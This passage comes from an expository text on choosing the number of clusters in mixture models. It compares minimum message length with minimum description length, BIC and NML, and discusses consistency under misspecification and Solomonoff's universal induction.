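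$$2^{L(p)}\sum_{q\notin F}2^{-L(q)}.$$

By Kraft's inequality, the sum over the whole list is at most one, so we can make this remainder as small as we like by putting enough rivals in $F$. Since $F$ is finite and each rival in it falls behind $p$ in proportion to the sample size, $p$ eventually beats them all.

This works for a list such as "a fair coin" and "a coin that lands heads three times in four". But a message can state a mixture's parameters only in rounded form, so the true mixture is almost never on the list, and the list itself changes because the best rounding gets finer as the sample grows. Barron and Cover had another theorem for a truth that is off the list but that the list approximates as closely as we like. In that case the distribution named by the shortest message approaches the true one. The rate depends on the smallest value of

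$$\frac{L(q)}{n}+D(p\,\|\,q),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This quantity is a trade-off between a short description spread over many readings and a close fit.

An estimate can converge to the true distribution without having the right number of components. If the true mixture has three distinct components, no sequence of two-component mixtures can approach it, so a convergent estimate must eventually have at least three. But it could have four, because a four-component mixture can be arbitrarily close to the true one if the extra component has a tiny weight or is nearly a copy of another.

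Ruling out four clusters requires showing that an unnecessary component improves the fit by less than its description adds to the message. This is easy in ordinary models, because an unnecessary parameter improves the maximised log-likelihood by an amount that does not grow with the sample. Celeux and colleagues explain that the standard argument fails for mixtures because an unnecessary component puts the parameters on the boundary of the parameter space, and a remainder term in the usual approximation is no longer uniformly bounded.

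Christine Keribin overcame this difficulty in her proof that BIC finds the true number when the component densities are bounded. Normal components that share one covariance matrix meet that condition. Elisabeth Gassiat and Ramon van Handel later proved a similar result for penalised likelihood with no fixed upper limit on the number of components, when the components are shifted copies of one distribution. Agostino Nobile showed in 1994 that the Bayesian posterior probability concentrates on the true number when the component shapes are right.

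Keribin's result makes it plausible that MML is consistent in the same cases, since MML's penalty also grows by about half the logarithm of the sample size per parameter. But it doesn't prove this, because MML's penalty for a component's own parameters depends on the number of points in that component. If a superfluous component covers only 20 points that happen to be close together, this part of the penalty stays the same however large the sample becomes. The length needed to state the component's weight still grows, and in a full message with explicit priors, it also takes extra length to locate a very narrow component within a wide range. A proof would have to show that this added length always exceeds the length saved by fitting such clumps.

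Kasarapu and Allison repeat a stronger argument, that MML is known to give consistent results for mixtures where AIC and BIC may not, because the number of parameters can grow with the data. Keribin's theorem shows that BIC is consistent for the number of clusters, at least for bounded densities. The rest of the argument relies on problems like the clinic with two readings per person, where MML's success depended on the prior. In a mixture, the number of parameters grows with the data only if the message must assign each thing to a single class, and partial assignment makes this unnecessary.

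### When no component has the right shape

All these theorems about the number of components require each true component to have exactly the shape the analyst assumes. Suppose instead that we repeatedly record how long four events take to occur, when events arrive at random, one a minute on average. These waiting times come from a single process and form a single skewed cluster, with a mean of 4 minutes, a standard deviation of 2 minutes, a peak at 3 minutes and a long tail to the right.

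The best single normal distribution adds about 0.089 nits per reading to the ideal code for these times. A mixture of two normals adds only about 0.02, a saving of nearly 0.07. One component has a weight of 0.62, a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 1.15; the other, which covers the tail, has a weight of 0.38, a mean of 5.65 and a standard deviation of 2.1. The second component adds three parameters, which lengthen the message by about $\tfrac32\ln n$ nits for $n$ readings, so two components give the shorter message once there are about 100 readings. A third component can save at most the remaining 0.02 nits per reading, so it cannot shorten the message until there are at least 450 or so.

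The number of components chosen grows without limit as readings are added, because no finite number of normal components reproduces the skewed distribution exactly. Whatever the number, adding enough components reduces the loss per reading. The total saving grows in proportion to the number of readings, while the description of the extra components grows only with the logarithm of that number, so with enough data the larger mixture is preferred. The same reasoning applies to MML, BIC and any other criterion whose penalty grows more slowly than the sample.

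Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) studied Bayesian mixtures with a prior that allows every whole number of components. In *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, they proved that if the true distribution is not a finite mixture of the assumed shape, the posterior probability of any given number of components goes to zero as data accumulate.

Their conditions are mild. Finite mixtures of the assumed shape must be able to approximate the true distribution as closely as we like, and the prior must give some weight to those that come close. Similar parameters must produce similar shapes, and different mixtures must give different distributions. As parameters go to extremes, the shapes must become either ever flatter or ever more sharply peaked. Normal components with unrestricted means and covariances satisfy all the conditions on shape.

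The proof relies on the posterior concentrating on distributions close to the truth. When the assumed component shape is wrong, then for any number $k$, some region around the truth contains no mixture with $k$ or fewer components, so the posterior eventually rules out every $k$. The same argument correctly rules out two components when the truth has three.

Cai and colleagues illustrated the theorem with samples of 50 to 10,000 readings. When the data came from one or two normal components, the posterior settled on the right number. When they came from one or two Laplace components, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal, the posterior favoured higher numbers as the sample grew. The number also kept rising in another test, where 1 or 10 per cent of the data came from a Laplace distribution and the rest from two normals. In that test the Laplace readings centre on 0 and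 the normals on 5 and 10, so an analyst could reasonably count three groups, and only numbers above three are plainly an effect of assuming the wrong shape.

They also analysed gene activity in 3,008 mouse brain cells. A random subset of 100 cells gave the accepted number of cell types, but larger subsets gave more and more components. Their model treated the 558 measured features as independent within a component, and they do not present this as a careful analysis of the cells. But they point out that a more elaborate component shape would only delay the problem unless it was exactly right.

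Setting an upper limit on the number of clusters does not help much either. Cai and colleagues show that the posterior then typically concentrates at the limit. Wallace and Dowe allowed up to about 100 classes, so if the assumed cluster shapes were wrong, the estimated number of clusters would reach a limit like theirs given enough data.

More flexible shapes are still useful, because the extra components then appear only in larger samples. Celeux and colleagues report that mixtures with skewed or heavy-tailed components often give a much better estimate of the number of clusters than normal mixtures. They also describe the slope heuristic, which sets the penalty per parameter from the data instead of from a formula. The analyst fits many mixtures and plots the log-likelihood against the number of parameters. Once the plot becomes a straight line, further components no longer reduce the error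 from the wrong shape and only fit noise. The analyst then sets the penalty per parameter to twice the slope of that line. This method tends to choose fewer components than BIC, and sometimes fewer than ICL.

### A case where more data never helps

When a cluster is skewed, the method gets the number of clusters wrong, but the estimated distribution keeps improving. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Peter Grünwald and John Langford describe a worse failure, in which picking the hypothesis with the shortest message keeps giving a bad one although a better one is among the candidates. They published a longer version in 2007. Their result concerns classifiers, which are rules that predict a label of 0 or 1 for each example, not clustering.

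In one version of their example, 60 per cent of the cases are hard and the rest are easy. A good classifier makes no errors on the easy cases and gets a third of the hard ones wrong, so its error rate is 20 per cent. The list also contains infinitely many bad classifiers. Each is right on every easy case and guesses at random on the hard ones, so its error rate is 30 per cent. Naming the $k$-th classifier on the list takes about $\log_2 k$ bits. The rest of the message identifies the labels that the classifier gets wrong.

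On 1,000 examples, the good classifier makes about 200 errors, and recording their positions takes about 722 bits. About one in every $2^{600}$ bad classifiers gets all 600 hard examples right by luck. Naming that classifier takes about 600 bits, and there are no errors to list, so its message is about 120 bits shorter than the good classifier's. It will still be wrong on 30 per cent of new examples.

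More data make the mistake worse. With 2,000 examples, a different bad classifier is the lucky one, and its advantage is about 240 bits. Grünwald and Langford proved that the probability of choosing a bad classifier tends to one, both for this two-part code and for the Bayesian classifier with the highest posterior probability. A Bayesian average over all the classifiers does no better. When the best classifier is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the chosen one can be wrong almost 36 per cent of the time.

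This does not contradict Barron and Cover, because none of the hypotheses is true. Each one assumes that errors are equally likely on every example, whereas the real errors fall only on the hard ones. Although this setup is artificial, *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) reports that Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen found the same failure in 2017 in a more natural problem, fitting a line or curve to data. They also showed that with a finite number of models the method eventually chooses the best one, but can choose very bad ones even when the sample is fairly large. Their remedy, the "Safe Bayesian" algorithm, uses the data to set the weight of the likelihood relative to the prior.

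Mixtures of normals avoid the worst of this. Grünwald and Langford note that Bayesian inference is known to converge to the closest available distribution, even under misspecification, when the set of hypotheses is closed under mixing, meaning that mixing two of its hypotheses gives another hypothesis in the set. They give the set of normal mixtures with any finite number of components as an example.

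Dowe is more optimistic about MML in general. After citing Barron and Cover, Dowe adds that the optimality result "appears to generalise" to data from outside the family of hypotheses, and refers to a passage in the 2007 version of Grünwald and Langford's paper. This is a conjecture. The code that fails in Grünwald and Langford's example is a two-part message that specifies a classifier and then lists its errors. For the conjecture to hold, either strict MML must have some feature that this code lacks, or the set of hypotheses must be richer, such as one in which the error rate can differ between kinds of example. Grünwald and Langford mention decision trees with a separate error rate for each branch as a case where the richer set removes the misspecification but makes the search space much larger.

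Even if the conjecture is true, it does not give a stable number of clusters. For the waiting times, consistency can only mean that the estimated distribution approaches the true one. No finite mixture of normals equals the true distribution, so a consistent method has to keep adding components as the data grow, rather than stopping at two.

### Is there a true number?

Some of the errors come from counting components when the question is about clusters. Celeux and colleagues insist on separating the two even when the assumed shapes are right. A component with a weight of 0.01 has about a 37 per cent chance of contributing no points to a sample of 100, so the sample may contain fewer clusters than the mixture has components. When the shapes are wrong, the difference goes the other way, as with the geyser eruptions.

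Baudry, Raftery and colleagues proposed starting with the mixture that BIC selects and merging its components. At each step they combine the two whose union most reduces the entropy of the assignments, until one cluster remains. This gives one clustering for each number of clusters, and all of them fit the data equally well because they have the same overall density. In their simulation, described earlier, merging each crossing pair turns BIC's six components into four clusters.

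For the waiting times, merging gives the answer we want. The two normals overlap so much that the assignments carry about 0.4 nits of uncertainty per reading, against the saving of about 0.07, so merging them removes a lot of ambiguity. ICL would not split the cluster at all, however many readings there were. More generally, Celeux and colleagues report a proof by Baudry that, as data accumulate, a close relative of ICL settles on the smallest number of clusters that best balances fitting the distribution and assigning things clearly. Because the number is defined by this balance, the proof does not require any of the mixtures to be true.

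But neither method discovers clusters from the data alone. Celeux and colleagues point out that if each cluster is itself a mixture of normals, reassigning normals from one cluster to another does not change the likelihood. Two long, narrow groups that cross could be two kinds of thing or one kind with a cross-shaped distribution, and no amount of data on the same measurements can show which. The analyst has to add an assumption, such as a prior under which normals in the same cluster have nearby means, or a rule that clusters should overlap as little as possible.

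In *What are the true clusters?* (2015), Christian Hennig argued that a data set has no single true clustering independent of what the researcher wants from it. One researcher may need clusters whose members are all similar to each other, while another may need clusters separated by gaps, even if some members of the same cluster differ greatly. These aims can conflict, so the researcher has to state the aim and choose a method that serves it. For the three-subject document collection, 16 components might suit someone browsing for closely related papers, and three would suit someone sorting the papers by subject.

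A zoologist could fairly object that species exist whatever anyone wants from a clustering. That is a reason to think some questions about kinds have true answers, but the number of components in a set of measurements need not be the answer to them. Dividing the seal skulls by sex as well as by species records the measurements concisely, but a zoologist counting species would still have to merge the males with the females.

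## How does minimum message length differ from minimum description length?

The Finnish information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced minimum description length (MDL) in 1978, ten years after Wallace and Boulton's paper on classification. Both principles select whatever gives the shortest record of the data, but they differ in what that record should contain, and Rissanen's later work widened the difference.

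### From two parts to one

Rissanen's first version was a two-part message. As in MML, the sender states the parameters in rounded form, at a length of about $\tfrac12\log n$ each for $n$ readings, and then encodes the data with them. For a family of distributions with $k$ parameters, the description length is

$$-\log p(x\mid\hat\theta)+\frac k2\log n ,$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the best-fitting value. This is BIC, which Schwarz published in the same year, with the sign reversed. Kontkanen, Myllymäki and colleagues (2013) note that the resemblance has led some people to believe that MDL and BIC are the same thing.

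In the 1980s Rissanen turned from individual hypotheses to whole families of them. He defined the stochastic complexity of the data as the fewest bits that can encode them using a given family. His *Stochastic Complexity and Modeling* proved a lower bound on this length, and therefore on prediction errors. Wallace and Dowe's *Refinements of MDL and MML Coding* distinguishes three versions of the idea: the length given by a likelihood averaged over a prior, the length of a two-part message, and the length of a two-part message with its redundancy removed. In 1996 Rissanen settled on a fourth, normalised maximum likelihood (NML), which Yuri Shtarkov had described in 1987.

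Every possible data set $x$ has a best-fitting member of the family, with parameters $\hat\theta(x)$. The likelihoods $p(x\mid\hat\theta(x))$ cannot serve as probabilities, because each uses a distribution picked after seeing the data, and together they add up to more than one. NML divides them by their sum:

$$p_{\mathrm{NML}}(x)=\frac{p(x\mid\hat\theta(x))}{\sum_y p(y\mid\hat\theta(y))}.$$

The sum runs over every data set $y$ of the same size, and it becomes an integral for continuous data. Its logarithm is the family's parametric complexity, which NML adds to the length of the best-fitting code.

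Take three tosses of a coin, with all possible biases as the family. Three heads have a maximum likelihood of 1, from a coin that always lands heads, and three tails do too. Each of the six mixed sequences has a maximum likelihood of $4/27$, from a coin whose chance of heads is 1/3 or 2/3. The sum is

$$1+1+6\times\tfrac{4}{27}=\tfrac{26}{9}\approx 2.89,$$

so the complexity is $\log_2 2.89\approx1.53$ bits. The table gives the length in bits for one particular sequence of each kind. The strict MML column assumes that all biases are equally likely beforehand. Its best code book then has just two estimates for the chance of heads: 0, for three tails, and 2/3, for everything else. (The mirror image is equally good.)

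| Sequence | Best fit in hindsight | NML | Strict MML | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads | 0 | 1.53 | 2.17 | 3 |
| Two heads, one tail | 2.75 | 4.29 | 3.17 | 3 |
| One head, two tails | 2.75 | 4.29 | 4.17 | 3 |
| Three tails | 0 | 1.53 | 2.00 | 3 |

For every sequence of three tosses, the NML code length is 1.53 bits longer than the length under the best-fitting coin. Any other code exceeds the best fit by more than that for at least one sequence, so NML has the smallest worst-case excess, without needing a prior. MML minimises the average length under a prior, so it can do better than NML on some sequences and worse on others. NML gives the family of all coins a shorter length than the fair coin after three heads, and a longer one after a mixed result.

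Peter Grünwald and Teemu Roos, in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, also explain MDL in terms of prediction. A code length equals the total loss of a forecaster who predicts each item from the earlier ones and loses $-\log p$ when an item they gave probability $p$ occurs. Suppose the forecaster, after seeing $m$ heads in $t$ tosses of a coin, gives the next head a probability of $(m+\tfrac12)/(t+1)$. For three heads in a row these probabilities are 1/2, 3/4 and 5/6, and the total loss is 1.68 bits, close to the NML length. This rule is the same as the Wallace–Freeman estimate for a coin. In MML, however, the estimate is made after all the data are seen and is part of the message.

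### Why the sum is infinite for normal distributions

Suppose the readings come from a normal distribution with a known standard deviation $\sigma$ and an unknown mean. Data centred on 5 have a member of the family that fits them as well as another member fits data centred on 5,000. Every possible location therefore contributes equally to the normalising sum. If the sample mean may lie anywhere in a range of width $a$, the sum is

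$$\frac{a\sqrt n}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}},$$

which grows without limit as $a$ grows. If the standard deviation is also free, tightly bunched data cause a second problem. Contributions grow like $1/\sigma^2$ as the standard deviation approaches zero, so the sum is infinite even when the mean is confined.

The simplest remedy is to limit the range of the mean. NML then adds $\ln(a\sqrt n/\sigma)-0.92$ nits, and MML with a flat prior over the same range adds $\ln(a\sqrt n/\sigma)-0.74$. The MML message is therefore 0.18 nits longer, which is the excess Wallace calculated for including an estimate.

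BIC omits the range altogether. The table shows the nits that each method adds for one parameter with 100 observations.

| Parameter | BIC and 1978 MDL | Wallace–Freeman | NML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads, after 50 heads | 2.30 | 2.25 | 2.58 |
| Mean, within a range of $100\sigma$ | 2.30 | 6.17 | 5.99 |

All three nearly agree for the coin. For the mean, BIC matches MML only if the prior range is about 2.1 standard deviations wide. When a cluster could lie anywhere in a wide region, BIC penalises adding a cluster less than MML does, and the difference does not depend on the sample size.

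The agreement between MML and NML is more general than this example. Let $F_1$ be the Fisher information in one observation. For regular families and large samples, the parametric complexity is approximately

$$\frac k2\ln\frac n{2\pi}+\ln\int\sqrt{|F_1(\theta)|}\,d\theta .$$

The length of the Wallace–Freeman message with a Jeffreys prior is given by the same expression plus at most 0.18 nits per parameter. With that prior, the Wallace–Freeman estimate is also the maximum likelihood estimate, so the two principles give the same estimates and almost the same lengths.

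### MDL methods for clustering

The normalising sum is harder to calculate for mixture models because it needs the best-fitting mixture for every data set that could have occurred, and there is no formula for it. *Long-tailed distributions of inter-event times as mixtures of exponential distributions* (2019) avoids this problem for waiting times, as most of this work does, by treating each observation's cluster label as part of the data, so the code states every label as well as every observation.

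For the labels alone, the sum adds up the maximum likelihoods of all possible ways to label $n$ things with $K$ clusters. Direct calculation takes time that grows like $n^K$. Petri Kontkanen and Petri Myllymäki found a short cut:

$$C_{K+2}(n)=C_{K+1}(n)+\frac nK\,C_K(n).$$

The sum is 1 for one cluster. For 100 things it is about 13.2 for two clusters, so the recursion gives 113.2 for three. The logarithms of the sums for two and three clusters are 2.6 and 4.7 nits. Wallace and Boulton's dictionary adds 2.3 nits in the earlier example of 100 things in two equal classes. *Stochastic complexity of vectors containing cluster structure* (Nicorici, Yli-Harja and Astola, 2026) also gives a formula for computing the code length of a labelled vector in linear time.

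The readings make the sum infinite again, so Hirai and Yamanishi restricted the data to those whose cluster centres lie within a fixed distance of the origin and whose variances exceed a fixed minimum. The choice of minimum matters a great deal, since by their formula lowering it tenfold in five dimensions adds about 29 nits per cluster. Hirai and Yamanishi (2012), in *Normalized Maximum Likelihood Coding for Exponential Family*, reduced this dependence by setting the limits to the values that fit the data best and then normalising a second time. The analyst still has to bound these limits, but the bounds affect the code length only through the logarithm of a logarithm. In five dimensions, widening the permitted range of variances from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of 100,000 adds only 1.1 nits per cluster.

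They tested the result on samples from mixtures of three to six normal components in three to six dimensions. For each criterion they recorded how many readings it needed to reach an average score of 0.8, where 1 means choosing the right number of clusters every time and errors lower the score. The doubly normalised criterion reached 0.8 in 11 of the 16 settings, BIC in three and AIC in none. With three clusters in five dimensions, the doubly normalised criterion needed 300 readings and the singly normalised version needed 800. BIC did better in one setting, with four clusters in three dimensions, where it needed 1,000 readings and the doubly normalised criterion needed 1,500.

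This is weaker evidence against BIC than it looks. They applied BIC to the readings and labels together, with a separate penalty for each cluster's size, so their version was closer to ICL than to the BIC most people use.

Hirai and Yamanishi later found an error in their formula for the normalized maximum likelihood (NML) code length. *Upper Bound on Normalized Maximum Likelihood Codes for Gaussian Mixture Models* (2017) shows that the formula gives an upper bound on the length instead of the length itself. It also shows that rescaling the data does not change which number of clusters is selected, and concludes that the earlier experimental results still hold. Because the bound overstates the length for every cluster, using it tends to select fewer clusters.

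The double normalisation takes time proportional to $n^2K$. Yamanishi and others then proposed the decomposed criterion, which normalises in two steps. *Detecting Hierarchical Changes in Latent Variable Models* (2020) defines it as the NML length of the readings given the labels plus the NML length of the labels. Computing the normalising terms takes time that grows only linearly with the amount of data and the size of the model. *An Information Theoretic Framework for Graph Novelty Generation via Latent Mixture Modeling* (2026) uses this criterion for mixtures.

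Some work combines MML and MDL. *Adaptive Mixtures of Factor Analyzers* (2015) starts from Figueiredo and Jain's MML criterion, then adds code lengths for the number of components and for the number of hidden dimensions in each, because MDL requires a message that the receiver can decode.

### Is a redundant message a fault?

According to Monash University's *Comparison of MDL and MML*, the two schools presented papers at the same Royal Statistical Society meeting in 1987. Their fullest argument appeared in *The Computer Journal* in 1999, where Wallace and Dowe exchanged comments with Rissanen on each other's papers and other statisticians joined in.

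Rissanen objected that MDL can encode the same data in fewer digits. In the coin-toss example, the probabilities implied by the strict MML lengths add up to 35/36 instead of 1 because the code book includes words that are never used. When the sender states an estimate of 2/3, the code for the data still reserves a word for three tails, even though the sender would have stated an estimate of 0 for that result. Rissanen's "complete coding" removes such words and shortens the others, which here saves $\log_2(27/26)$, or about 0.05 bits.

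Wallace and Dowe replied that complete coding undermines the estimates. If we double the number of estimates in the code book, naming one takes one more bit, but each covers half as many data sets, so complete coding shortens the rest of the message by at least one bit. There is no reason to stop doubling until each estimate covers only data sets that are equally informative about the parameter, and then the value of the estimate doesn't affect the message length. For example, if the sender has already revealed that three tosses gave one head, the three possible orders are equally likely whether the stated chance of heads is 1/3 or 0.9.

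The redundancy is usually small. For 1,000 tosses, Wallace and Dowe put it at 0.175 nits on average and never more than 1.14. But they admitted a "serious deficiency" in one case, a uniform distribution of known width and unknown centre. When the readings span nearly the whole width, they determine the centre very precisely, and the strict MML message can be far too long. Wallace and Dowe fixed this with an idea from complete coding. The sender first states the span of the readings, which gives no information about the centre but shows how precisely to state it. The resulting three-part message is exactly as short as the ideal code.

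Wallace and Dowe, in *Rejoinder*, attributed the dispute to different aims and saw no contradiction between the two methods. The aim of MML is to find a fully specified hypothesis, so its message has to include something that the data alone do not determine. MDL is meant to choose a family of hypotheses and can leave the parameters out.

They also doubted that "the family" is always well defined. For example, $x^{23}$ is simpler than $x^{32}$ if we group polynomials by degree, but $x^{32}$ is simpler if we count multiplications, since it needs five and $x^{23}$ needs six. The problem is milder for mixtures, because the obvious way to group them is by number of components, but the analyst still has to decide whether mixtures with and without correlations belong to the same family.

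Rissanen also held that MDL works on a wider range of problems, and that MML gives inferior results or fails completely when the model family has no fixed number of parameters. Wallace and Dowe answered that he had given no example, and offered two against NML. For the uniform distribution, NML gives every data set the same complexity. For counts of the trials needed to reach a fixed number of successes, its normalising sum is infinite. These are real defects, but they do not show that MML is better in general.

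Later MDL researchers have sided with Rissanen on redundancy. In *The Minimum Description Length Principle* (2007), Grünwald calls the two-part version "crude" MDL and contrasts it with "refined" MDL. Grünwald and Roos concluded in 2019 that there is no conceptual or mathematical need for two-part codes, since the known convergence guarantees extend to estimators that don't use them. They add that two-part codes remain useful in practice for irregular models, including mixtures, because NML is hard to compute for these models.

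### Priors and luckiness

MML requires a prior, which may express an investigator's opinion. Wallace and Dowe thought that people bring expectations to every study and should state them. Rissanen wanted to avoid this, but he still had to restrict the parameters to keep the normalising sum finite. Wallace and Dowe found the restrictions arbitrary, as did the statistician Philip Dawid, who called them "unsatisfying" in a comment.

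Wallace and Dowe also criticised the Jeffreys prior, to which NML is nearly equivalent in large samples. They described an observer who stands inside a circular railway track, away from its centre, and estimates where a train is. The Jeffreys prior assigns a higher probability to the train being on the nearby stretch of track, where the observer's measurements are most sensitive. They considered it "clearly rather silly" for beliefs about the train to depend on where the observer stands.

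Wallace and Dowe also objected that NML depends on results that never occurred. In their example, an experiment stops after 100 successes or 3,000 trials, and it reaches 100 successes at trial 469. The experimenters then learn that the equipment would have broken after 500 trials. That changes the set of possible results, and with it the normalising sum, although the actual results are the same. The objection is fair in principle, but Wallace and Dowe exaggerate when they describe the two complexities as substantially different. Calculating the sums shows that the complexities differ by only about 0.3 nits, or about 0.8 if the original limit had been 300,000 trials.

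Dawid and the statistician Bertrand Clarke both saw the schools as closer together. Dawid concluded that "Bayes is a good thing". His main criticism of both principles was that their emphasis on the shortest code leaves out the loss a decision-maker would suffer from a wrong choice. Wallace and Dowe answered that one can convert message lengths into probability or likelihood ratios and then apply any loss function. In *Discussion of the Papers by Rissanen, and by Wallace and Dowe*, Clarke argued that Rissanen's method is compatible with Bayesian inference, because the prior can be seen as giving the code lengths for the first part of a two-part message. He grouped MML and MDL with the work of Kolmogorov and Solomonoff as a family of methods based on two-stage coding, alongside the AIC and BIC families. He thought MDL resembles BIC only when the number of parameters is finite.

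MDL researchers have since given up hope of avoiding such choices altogether. They now often multiply the likelihood by a "luckiness function" $v(\theta)$, chosen to make the sum finite, before maximising and normalising. *LNML-based Causal Discovery with Latent Confounders* (2026), for instance, uses one to favour causal diagrams with few arrows. Grünwald and Roos acknowledge that the choice of $v$ is often partly subjective, but maintain that $v$ differs from a prior in meaning. A Bayesian who gives a sparse model a high prior thinks the model is likely to be true, whereas an MDL user who gives it a high luckiness value hopes it will predict well from a small sample.

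The distinction affects what the user may claim afterwards much more than it affects the calculation. A user who sets a minimum variance for clusters influences how many clusters are found, just as Wallace and Boulton did when they set the range of a prior.

### The same data under both principles

The decomposed criterion gives nearly the same answers as the 1968 message in the earlier example of 100 things from two equal groups. The table gives total lengths in nits, leaving out the same constant as before. For the criterion, the means have the same range as in the 1968 message, and each cluster's standard deviation can be anywhere between 0.1 and the standard deviation of the whole population.

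| Distance between centres | Method | One cluster | Two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1968 MML message | 153.4 | **131.9** |
| 5 | Decomposed NML | 156.8 | **135.0** |
| 3 | 1968 MML message | **113.3** | 121.7 |
| 3 | Decomposed NML | **116.3** | 125.3 |

Lowering the minimum standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.01 would reduce the advantage of two clusters at distance 5 from 21.8 nits to 19.5.

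MML and MDL answers can mean different things even when they give the same number of clusters. When both methods choose two, the MML answer is a hypothesis that states each cluster's centre and spread and has a posterior probability relative to its rivals, while the MDL answer is that the family of two-cluster distributions compresses these data best. Wallace and Dowe described the MDL ratio between families as "something akin to a likelihood". Rissanen, in his foreword to Grünwald's book, denied that the aim is to estimate any true mechanism behind the data. Grünwald counts this as an advantage, since an MDL result is still meaningful when no candidate is true. No finite mixture of normals fits the skewed waiting times exactly, but an MDL user can report the most economical number of normals for this sample without having to call it the number of clusters.

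The two approaches can also give different numbers of clusters, mainly because later MML programs use partial assignment, whereas the decomposed criterion encodes every label in full. If each thing takes the label of its likelier cluster, the criterion has the same limit as the 1968 message and can never separate two equal groups whose centres are less than about 3.04 standard deviations apart.

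## How is a two-part message related to Solomonoff's universal induction?

MML and MDL both measure the length of data in a code designed for a particular family of distributions, such as mixtures of normals. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin allowed any code that a computer can decode. This gives their theory stronger guarantees, but nobody can compute the quantities it uses. By 1996 Wallace was describing MML and MDL as applications of an approach Solomonoff had proposed first.

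### Universal machines and the shortest program

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite list of rules and a tape of unlimited length. At each step it reads one symbol, writes another, and moves along the tape. Dowe gives an example that uses five rules to add two numbers written as runs of 1s. The machine fills the gap between the runs with a 1, then erases a 1 from the far end.

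A universal machine $U$ can imitate every other Turing machine. For each machine $M$ there is a string $c_M$ such that $U$, given $c_M$ followed by any input $s$, prints what $M$ prints given $s$. The string $c_M$ works like an interpreter that lets one computer run programs written for another.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ print $x$ and stop:

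$$K_U(x)=\min\{\,|p| : U(p)=x\,\}.$$

In this section, $K$ means complexity and $T$ is the number of clusters. No program may be the beginning of another, so the programs form a prefix code and satisfy Kraft's inequality.

A string of 1,000 zeros has low complexity because its program needs only a fixed instruction to print zeros, plus about 17 bits to state the number 1,000 and mark where the number ends. Most strings have no such short program. There are fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs shorter than $n-10$ bits, so fewer than one string in 1,000 of any length $n$ has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

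The complexity depends on the machine, but only within limits. If $V$ is another universal machine, $U$ can run the shortest $V$-program for $x$ after reading the interpreter $c_V$, so

$$K_U(x)\le K_V(x)+|c_V| .$$

The same argument works in the other direction with a different interpreter, so the two complexities never differ by more than a constant that is the same for every string. The constant is negligible for a very long string but may not be for a small data set, because an interpreter can easily take thousands of bits. In the earlier example of 100 things from two groups five standard deviations apart, two classes beat one by only 31 bits. Dowe regards the choice of machine as a choice of prior.

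### Algorithmic probability

Suppose we toss a fair coin to produce the input for $U$, one bit at a time. The chance of producing a particular program of $l$ bits is $2^{-l}$, so the chance that the machine prints $x$ and stops is

$$P_U(x)=\sum_{s\,:\,U(s)=x}2^{-|s|}.$$

Solomonoff's aim was prediction, so he also counted programs that print $x$ and then keep printing. His algorithmic probability, $M(x)$, is the chance that the output begins with $x$.

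The shortest program contributes the most to the total. If the programs for $x$ have lengths of 20, 22, 22 and 25 bits, the shortest one accounts for about 65 per cent of it. The shortest program always accounts for at least a fixed fraction of the total, because by a theorem of Leonid Levin, $K_U(x)$ exceeds $-\log_2 P_U(x)$ by at most a constant. Levin conjectured that the same was true of Solomonoff's version. According to Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Péter Gács disproved this, but the gap grows very slowly with the length of the string.

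### Solomonoff's convergence theorem

Algorithmic probability gives a forecast of the next symbol. After the string $x$, the probability that the next bit is 0 is $M(x0)/M(x)$. Suppose that the bits really come from a random source $\mu$ whose probabilities a computer can calculate, and let $K(\mu)$ be the length of the shortest program that calculates them. Let $S_n$ be the expected squared difference between the forecast for bit $n$ and the true probability. Solomonoff proved that

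$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}S_n\;\le\;\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu).$$

The proof uses code lengths. With probability $2^{-K(\mu)}$, the random input begins with the shortest program for $\mu$, and the later input bits supply the randomness for sampling from $\mu$. So $M(x)$ is at least $2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$ for every string $x$. A code based on $M$ is therefore at most $K(\mu)$ bits longer than the code based on the true source, no matter how long the data is. The expected excess is the sum of the expected excesses for each bit, and a forecast that misses the true probability by $\Delta$ adds at least $2\Delta^2$ nits. The expected sum of squared errors is therefore at most half of $K(\mu)\ln 2$.

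For a source that takes 100 bits to describe, the squared errors add up to at most 34.7. The expected number of forecasts that miss by 0.1 or more is then at most about 3,500, even if the sequence never ends. For a source of 1,000 bits, both limits are ten times as large.

Vitányi and Li add that $S_n$ falls to zero faster than $1/n$. A finite total does not guarantee this, because the errors could be concentrated in widely spaced forecasts. They also prove that, with probability one, the ratio of the forecast to the true probability tends to one. In their example, where the digits of π alternate with random digits, the forecast eventually gives each random digit a probability close to 1/10 and each digit of π a probability close to 1.

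Suppose the measurements of 1,000 skulls come from a mixture whose parameters a computer can calculate. If Solomonoff's induction receives the measurements one after another, its forecasts approach those of the true mixture. We do not have to specify that there are clusters or what shape they have. But the forecasts do not include a number of clusters, so we have to choose a hypothesis to get one.

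### Why neither quantity can be computed

No program can calculate $K_U(x)$ for every $x$. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above one million bits. The second program would need only the first program, a few more instructions, and the number one million. If these took 50,000 bits in total, a 50,000-bit program would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. No program can calculate $P_U(x)$ either, because $-\log_2 P_U(x)$ is always within a constant of $K_U(x)$, and an estimate that close would lead to the same contradiction.

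We can approach the complexity of $x$ from above. A computer can run every program in turn, a few steps at a time, and keep the shortest one that has printed $x$ so far. The estimate will eventually be right, but we can never be sure that it is, because there will always be shorter programs still running and no general method can determine which of them will ever stop.

### Explanations as inputs to a machine

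Wallace had taken a step from MML towards this theory long before 1999. Wallace and Georgeff (1983), in *A General Objective for Inductive Inference*, defined an explanation of some data as an input to a machine that satisfies three conditions:

- The machine prints the data when it reads the input.
- The input begins with a theory, and the rest divides into pieces, each of which reproduces one item of data when it follows the theory.
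- The input is shorter than the data.

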